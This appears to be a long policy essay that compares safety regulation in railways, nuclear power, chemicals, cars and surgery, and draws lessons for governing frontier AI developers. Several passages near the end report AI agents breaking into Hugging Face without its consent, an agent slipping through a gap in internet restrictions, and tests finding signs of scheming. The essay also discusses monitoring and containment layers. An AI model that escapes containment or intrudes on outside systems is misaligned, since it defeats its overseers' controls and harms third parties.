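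People died during the wait for PTC. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a bend too fast in DuPont, Washington, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that PTC would have prevented the derailment. Installation could be dangerous too. Two Amtrak employees died in South Carolina in February 2018 when their train ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked freight train. The railroad had turned off the line's signals to upgrade them for PTC. The British committee's chairman had worried about this kind of danger in 1908.

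In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that positive train control would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits worth $440 million to $674 million. The estimated cost was about 20 times the benefit. The estimate left out possible business benefits, such as running trains closer together, which were harder to predict.

The NTSB has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths. That averages about six deaths a year, but one crash can kill many people, so deaths in the few years since 2020 are not a reliable measure of PTC's effect. PTC also does not prevent every kind of accident. It does not monitor wheel bearings, and an overheated bearing caused the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026).

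### The cost test for US nuclear plants

Congress could order PTC despite the FRA's figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has less freedom because of its own "backfit rule", 10 CFR 50.109. To require a change at a plant it has already approved (a "backfit"), the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public and that this increase justifies the cost.

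The NRC does not have to weigh the cost of a change, however, if the plant is breaking existing requirements or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety a plant needs to operate. A federal court ruled in 1987 that the NRC could not consider cost when setting that minimum.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a $50 million change would prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of harm, and the plant will run for 20 more years. If the chance of the accident is one in a million each year, the expected benefit is $100 billion × 0.000001 × 20 = $2 million, and the change fails the test. If the chance is one in 10,000, the benefit is $200 million, and the change easily justifies its cost. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe directly.

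In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every US nuclear plant to prepare to keep its reactors and used fuel cool if it lost normal power. Plants had to protect portable pumps and generators from extreme events and arrange for more equipment to be brought in from off site. The NRC decided that these measures were necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that they were worth the money.

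Plants had to submit plans by February 2013 and finish the work by the end of 2016 at the latest. Most met these deadlines, but the NRC gave some reactors of an older design more time to coordinate the work with installing new vents. The industry estimated that it spent about $4 billion on all post-Fukushima measures. No US plant has needed the equipment in a comparable emergency, so its effect on safety can only be estimated.

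A proposal about used fuel failed the cost test. Plants keep used fuel in deep pools of water, where it could overheat and catch fire if the water drained away. The proposal would have made plants move older fuel into dry containers sooner, leaving less in the pools. In 2013, the NRC's staff concluded that this would bring only a minor or limited gain in safety, which did not justify the cost. The commissioners agreed the next year.

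Critics, including the physicist Edwin Lyman, objected that the main analysis ignored harm more than 50 miles from the plant. Counting more of the harm would raise the benefit, just as a higher probability does in the example.

The backfit rule protects plant owners from expensive changes that achieve little, but it puts the burden of proof on the regulator. That burden would be heavier for an AI regulator with the same rule, because frontier models have so little accident history. The regulator might have to rely on an exception such as the one for adequate protection, or drop requirements whose benefits it could not calculate.

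### Which operators met their deadlines

| Case | Original deadline | When operators complied | Cost | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic couplers, US railways | 1 January 1898 | 94% of vehicles by mid-1900, before the extended deadline of 1 August | "Great expense", according to the railroads, but also higher productivity | Injury rate down by more than two-thirds from 1894 to 1902; less lasting fall in deaths |
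| Safety cases, UK offshore platforms | Submission by 30 November 1993; acceptance by 30 November 1995 | Both on time, apart from one case a day late, but some improvements came later | About £1 billion on safety before Cullen reported; not all for safety cases | Many operators committed to major improvements; effect on accidents uncertain |
| PTC, US railways | 31 December 2015 | December 2020 | FRA estimate of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years | Designed to prevent accidents that killed about six people a year; too early to measure |
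| Emergency equipment, US nuclear plants | End of 2016 at the latest | Mostly on time; extensions for some plants | About $4 billion for all post-Fukushima measures | Not yet needed in a comparable emergency |

Nuclear plants mostly met an expensive deadline, so cost alone does not explain who was late. A platform or a nuclear plant could comply largely by itself, but a railroad's equipment had to work with other railroads' equipment. Agreeing on a standard early helped with couplers. With positive train control (PTC), the companies were still working out how their systems would communicate as the deadline approached.

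The credibility of the threat behind the deadline also mattered. The HSE could close one platform without stopping the others, so operators had reason to believe it would close any that missed the deadline. Closing much of the American rail network would have hurt passengers and factories across the country, and Congress postponed the deadline instead. A government might face the same difficulty in shutting down an AI model that thousands of businesses depend on.

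Requiring offshore operators and nuclear plants to submit documents well before the final deadline probably helped, because regulators could find problems early. But railroads also had to submit PTC plans in 2010, and they didn't finish until 2020 because they still needed radio frequencies and finished software.

An AI developer can write a model report or delay a release without its rivals' help, much as a platform operator could prepare its own safety case. Outside evaluation is more like PTC because it depends on people the developer does not control. If every developer needs qualified evaluators by the same date, some may miss the deadline even if they start early.

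## Do standards adopted by choice change what an industry does?

Regulators could shut down a North Sea platform or an American nuclear plant that missed its deadline. Many AI safety commitments carry no such threat, so industries that adopted standards by choice may be a closer comparison. Their results differ widely. US chemical companies that promised to reduce pollution did so no faster than other chemical companies, while 20 carmakers kept a promise to fit automatic brakes to nearly all their new cars.

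Anyone studying a voluntary standard has to account for which companies choose to join. If careful companies are more likely to join, members will have better records even if the standard changes nothing. If companies with poor records join to improve their reputations, the standard may look harmful when it isn't.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution and accident prevention, but set no limits on emissions. In a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy one requirement of the pollution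 code by using less office paper.

A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

Informal pressure might still have worked. Executives could embarrass their peers at meetings, members could share ways to cut waste, and the codes might gradually change what managers considered normal. But a company could also join for the reputation and leave the expensive work to others. Membership could even hide its carelessness, because outsiders would find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones.

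King and Lenox tested these possibilities with official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit, and subtracted that estimate from the facility's actual emissions. A positive result meant the facility was dirtier than expected.

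Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That second test has little data because it depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

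Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with who joins. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes part of the programme although nothing else has changed there.

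"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly three and a half years of that decline. One possible reason is that members felt less outside pressure once they had joined.

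The size of that increase is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some of its calculations. The method also assumes that Dow does not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

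The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. An accident can injure a company's own workers and stop production, so members had more to gain from preventing one than from cutting emissions that the law allowed.

### What outside certification added

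The association began to overhaul Responsible Care in 2002. It replaced the codes with a management system and, from 2005, required outside auditors to certify it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

Later measurements were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other plants. Across 821 plants, it found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant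 effect on their frequency or severity.

Certification may have had an effect that these results missed, since accidents are rare and emissions vary a good deal from year to year. But there are two reasons to expect a small effect. First, the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI has the same limitation. Second, laws and regulations covered about 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so there was less left for a voluntary scheme to add.

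The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, still reports progress. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, and members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen 45% since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose 14%. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of either change is due to Responsible Care.

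### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the US nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees found that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. He chose the title because an accident at one careless utility threatened all the others.

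The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each site every two years. Some were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, but none could come from the utility under inspection. They reviewed the plant's records, watched its operations and observed its crews in simulated emergencies. Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown.

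INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, charged less to insure plants with better grades. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No utility has tried to leave INPO, and the commission thought any that did would probably lose its insurance.

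INPO had the backing of the nuclear regulator, the NRC, which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan for restarting it, INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

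INPO still grades plants from 1 to 5, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff, including those on loan, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It gives the insurer copies of its evaluation reports. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

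### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants have become more reliable since 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns. Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Its contribution is much harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no similar non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities already had strong reasons to avoid another accident. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

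Some of the evidence also comes from INPO. In its section of the NRC's 2026 report, INPO states that far fewer plants now receive low grades, and INPO awards those grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

Still, Peach Bottom shows that INPO could impose consequences, which Responsible Care rarely even threatened. King and Lenox point to several advantages INPO had over the chemical programme: fewer members, regulation that limited competition between them, and the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". SAFA, the planned standards body for frontier AI, would also start with few members, but they compete fiercely and it has no such regulator behind it.

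The oil spill commission wanted oil companies to set up a similar institute, but it warned that they had more varied technology than nuclear plants and more secrets to protect from each other. It also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had long lobbied against stricter safety rules.

### The carmakers' braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new light vehicles in the United States by September 2022. The system uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The carmakers accounted for more than 99% of the US market. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. NHTSA expected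 the pledge to bring the technology to all new cars three years sooner than a formal rule would.

The carmakers broadly kept to their timetable. By the end of 2023, the IIHS reported that all 20 had fitted the system to at least 95% of the light vehicles they made for the US market in the previous production year. Earlier IIHS research had found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning hit the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them.

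The promise was easy to check because a car either had the system or did not, and NHTSA and the IIHS published each company's progress. The technology was already on sale, and carmakers earned better safety ratings for fitting it, so some would have done so without the pledge. Nearly the whole market took part, so a carmaker had little reason to fear that a cheaper rival would leave the system out.

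The pledge set only modest requirements for the brakes. A system qualified if it cut a car's speed by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 mph and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph would still hit the obstacle, though with 64% less energy. The pledge did not require systems to detect pedestrians.

Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in April 2024. The rule requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. A car at that speed has about six times as much energy as at 25 mph. Cars must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029 and estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

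The industry's main trade association argued that the stricter standard's no-contact requirement was practically impossible to meet with available technology, and sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. The pledge brought a basic version of the technology to almost every new car about seven years before the rule's deadline, but the same carmakers resisted a more demanding version.

### Do certificates make companies safer?

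Customers can use a certificate to identify companies that are safer than average, even if certification didn't make those companies any safer. Suppose certified factories had 3.6 injuries per 100 workers each year before certification and 3 afterwards, while the rate at uncertified factories fell from 5.2 to 5. The gap grew from 1.6 to 2, so certification may explain 0.4 of it. A customer choosing a supplier benefits from the whole gap, but a government that made certification compulsory could expect to prevent at most 0.4 injuries per 100 workers each year.

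In a 2010 study of the quality management standard ISO 9001, David Levine and Michael Toffel matched California companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, for a sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a small effect on injuries is not very surprising.

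Studies of ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, have produced conflicting findings on emissions. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 US facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, after allowing for differences in who adopted the standard. They called such standards "weak swords" because outside auditors check members but the public does not see the results. The same year, King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that certification showed that a facility had an environmental management system but was not associated with lower emissions.

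Differences in how seriously companies apply the standard may explain some of this. In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, although both had the same certificate. The average effect across both groups could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the mix.

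More recent research studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel used US government injury records to separate the two effects. They found that workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and that their injuries fell further afterwards. This is stronger evidence for certification than the Responsible Care studies provide. But managers can count the injuries at their own workplace and pay for many of them, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

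### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. Teams go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and a rural district of Tanzania. The hospitals recorded results for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards.

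In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations across 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
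| Haynes and others (2009), eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and others (2014), 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study. In Ontario they fell by less than a tenth, which could easily have been due to chance. The margin of error runs from about a 20% reduction to about a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

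The surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many Ontario teams had probably not used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations, but they supplied those figures themselves, and a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. Practice did improve in the eight-hospital study, where researchers tracked six specific safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. Compliance scores for AI developers that rely on the companies' own documents have the same weakness as Ontario's figures.

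The hospitals had also prepared differently. Those in the first study had chosen to take part and had local leaders, training and regular feedback. Many Ontario hospitals had little of this support before the reporting requirement began.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway, or staff might have taken more care because researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals partly resolves the doubt about the first study. Researchers introduced the checklist to different surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

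A voluntary programme in South Carolina helped hospitals with training and with adapting the checklist to their own work. Fourteen hospitals completed it. Between 2010 and 2013, their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84%, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. However, the fourteen had chosen to join and had stayed to the end, so they may have been the most likely to improve anyway.

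## Should requirements come step by step or all at once?

Under their braking pledge, carmakers put basic automatic brakes in nearly every new American car years before the law required better ones, but they then fought the stricter rule. The early adoption supports incremental requirements, while the later opposition supports comprehensive ones, which companies have to meet all at once. People who write rules for AI developers face the same choice.

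### The case for going step by step

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which gives his own views rather than the company's, he argues that it is much easier for a law to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice can be adopted without slowing the industry. He wants companies to keep adopting more measures that do not slow them down, so that regulators can later make those measures compulsory.

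A rule built this way can only be as good as the practice it copies. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison with other industries, a developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only a little over half. Karnofsky acknowledges part of the problem. Several laws now require a framework, but he doesn't think any legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

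Step-by-step requirements also tend to arrive sooner. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one, while the EU had to postpone the AI Act's full set of duties for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026) considers those duties excessive and says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave Brussels more time. But the companies' quick adoption was on paper. Anthropic didn't activate the stricter safeguards in its policy until May 2025, 20 months after publishing it.

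Rule-makers can learn from early steps what to require next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A full list of tests fixed beforehand would have left out the new ones.

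Learning such lessons may harm other people, though. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test. Lessons can also come too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The last premise is that rule-makers can tighten a modest rule later. Anthropic favours a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risks grow. But each tightening needs a new decision, and by then the companies that oppose it have had time to organise. They can also press for the existing rule to be loosened.

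Karnofsky also argues for getting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He says burdensome measures with modest benefits take safety staff away from better work, tempt people to follow the letter of a rule and not its spirit, and cause a backlash against safety in general. But the company itself usually measures the pain, and it has an interest in the result.

### The case for requiring everything together

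Partial measures may leave gaps. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews criticisms that the early company frameworks were too vague, narrow and hard for outsiders to verify. It proposes that standards bodies define a shared list of the simpler abilities that lead to dangerous ones, and that developers write safety cases at several points in a model's development. Because a safety case covers the whole system, a reviewer can object to anything it leaves out. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would probably gain work from such a scheme.

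After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. It now organises its protections in four layers, so that if one fails, the others can limit the damage.

This premise is weaker for harms that a single known measure would prevent. In a report on research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A narrow rule requiring those methods would have helped, even before other requirements were in place.

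A second worry is that an early minimum will never be raised. Karnofsky had hoped that lawmakers would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum, but he also foresaw that, if political will was weak, these practices "might be the best we could get".

A law can itself set a ceiling on safety requirements. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules under which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block their release. The plan would also have overridden state laws on the same risks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing and tools. If those proved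 inadequate, states could not have compensated with their own laws.

Others think this limit is sensible. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the plan reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without secrecy, would not turn into a licensing system. States can also go beyond the minimum, as long as no clause overrides state law.

Supporters of comprehensive rules also fear that AI capabilities will advance faster than step-by-step requirements. Pistillo notes that when OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. About a year later it had o1 and o3, and tests had found signs of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's aims. The framework did not cover scheming. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories",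 which the company was studying but had not yet brought under its main thresholds.

By August 2026, OpenAI was rebuilding its safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company reported significant costs and delays, and estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI might have avoided some of the disruption by building the controls earlier.

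But advances in models can make a comprehensive rule outdated too. In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it could not specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. A legislature would have had the same difficulty, and the longer it spent writing a complete rule, the older the rule's assumptions would have been when it took effect.

### Three routes to harm

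An invented example shows when partial measures work. Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year, split equally among three routes, and each route has a safeguard that prevents 90% of its harm. Adopting one safeguard then prevents 30 units.

If the routes are independent, each safeguard reduces harm by 30. If the harm comes from attackers who can move freely to any open route, the first two safeguards don't reduce it. The third closes the last open route, and harm drops to 10. The middle column assumes that half of the blocked harm moves elsewhere while a route remains open.

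| Safeguards in place | Independent routes | Half of blocked harm moves | All blocked harm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| Two | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Three | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Timing matters as well. Suppose an incremental rule adds one safeguard at the start of each year, while a comprehensive rule introduces all three together but takes longer to agree. Total harm over three years would be:

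| Rule | Independent routes | All blocked harm moves |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard each year | 70 + 40 + 10 = 120 | 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 |
| All three from year 2 | 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 | 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 |
| All three from year 3 | 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 | 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 |

A comprehensive rule that arrives a year late does as well as the incremental rule when routes are independent, and much better when attackers can switch routes. If it arrives two years late, it does no better in either case. The main danger of the incremental rule is that it stops early. If the third safeguard never comes, harm continues at 40 a year when routes are independent and at 100 a year when attackers can switch.

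Many accidents and everyday harms are largely independent of each other, so measures against them can be useful one at a time. For example, if a developer stops its chatbot from reinforcing a distressed user's false beliefs, an office agent does not become more likely to delete the wrong files.

Deliberate misuse is closer to the other columns. Someone whose request fails can rephrase it, try another company's model or download one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones, and users can remove their safeguards. Switching models still takes time and may mean using a weaker one, so one company's safeguards probably prevent some harm. A single measure can also replace several if it applies at a step many attackers must take. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could stop a would-be weapon maker regardless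 of which model gave the instructions.

A model that is out of control can also behave like a mobile attacker, even when no person intends harm. OpenAI found that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. In September 2026, one of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Closing most of the gaps may achieve little if a model keeps trying until it finds one that is still open.

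### California's three bills

California tried a broad law first. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

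A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, ending a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (meetrajeshwar, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and protects whistleblowers, according to *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). The law does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down.

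In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which again addressed outside checks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. In a press release, the California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary and credits the idea to the governor's expert panel on AI. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which creates the register of AI auditors. In an analysis of SB 813 written before the final vote, a California State Assembly committee describes two kinds of audit, one that checks whether a model complies with state law and one that assesses it against an "advanced safety standard".

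The bills support the claim that legislators can pass smaller steps sooner and then add to them. They also prepared for later requirements, since a compulsory audit would be hard to enforce without qualified auditors. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed.

More than two years after SB 1047 was vetoed, California's step-by-step approach still does not require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, which the bill would have required. This does not show that SB 1047 would have worked better. It might have been amended or delayed, as the AI Act was, and California would have needed to find auditors quickly.

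### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a sequence of capability thresholds, each with a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and implied that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

The pause always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version allowed looser safeguards in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

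The early steps changed what Anthropic did. To meet ASL-3, it built classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says the policy got many departments to cooperate on this work, including those responsible for production systems, customer complaints and outside partners. He believes Anthropic's models would not otherwise have become so resistant to jailbreaks in this area, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

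Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry, and it dropped the pause pledge. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
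- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

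Karnofsky adds that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not passed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He also doubts that rivals would have paused too, because some would have seen a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

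Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that also covers certain models used only by its staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, kept this structure.

Williams and Freund make several criticisms. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and publishing a report that admits the risks would cause less alarm than a pause. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise was firm. Other developers may weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. The new system also relies heavily on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and needs outside review only in narrow circumstances. They also argue that if the obstacle is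 that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

They nonetheless came to view the change more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective ones if the cost was comparable. They also thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

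This history is partial evidence against both approaches. The early steps brought real safeguards, but Anthropic removed the later ones from its binding commitments when they became demanding, as critics of incremental rules predict. Yet the upper levels were also an attempt to promise complete protection in advance. They failed because the company could not define or achieve that protection alone, whereas a law would at least have bound its competitors too.

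### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI took a more comprehensive approach to one stage of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

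The documentation has to cover three things together: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu describes how the review would work. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

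The dissent report and the vetoes could help prevent the rubber-stamping that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". But the reviewers all work for the company, whereas Britain's offshore regulator could shut down a platform. The proposal also has a large gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal does not cover models being used inside or outside the company.

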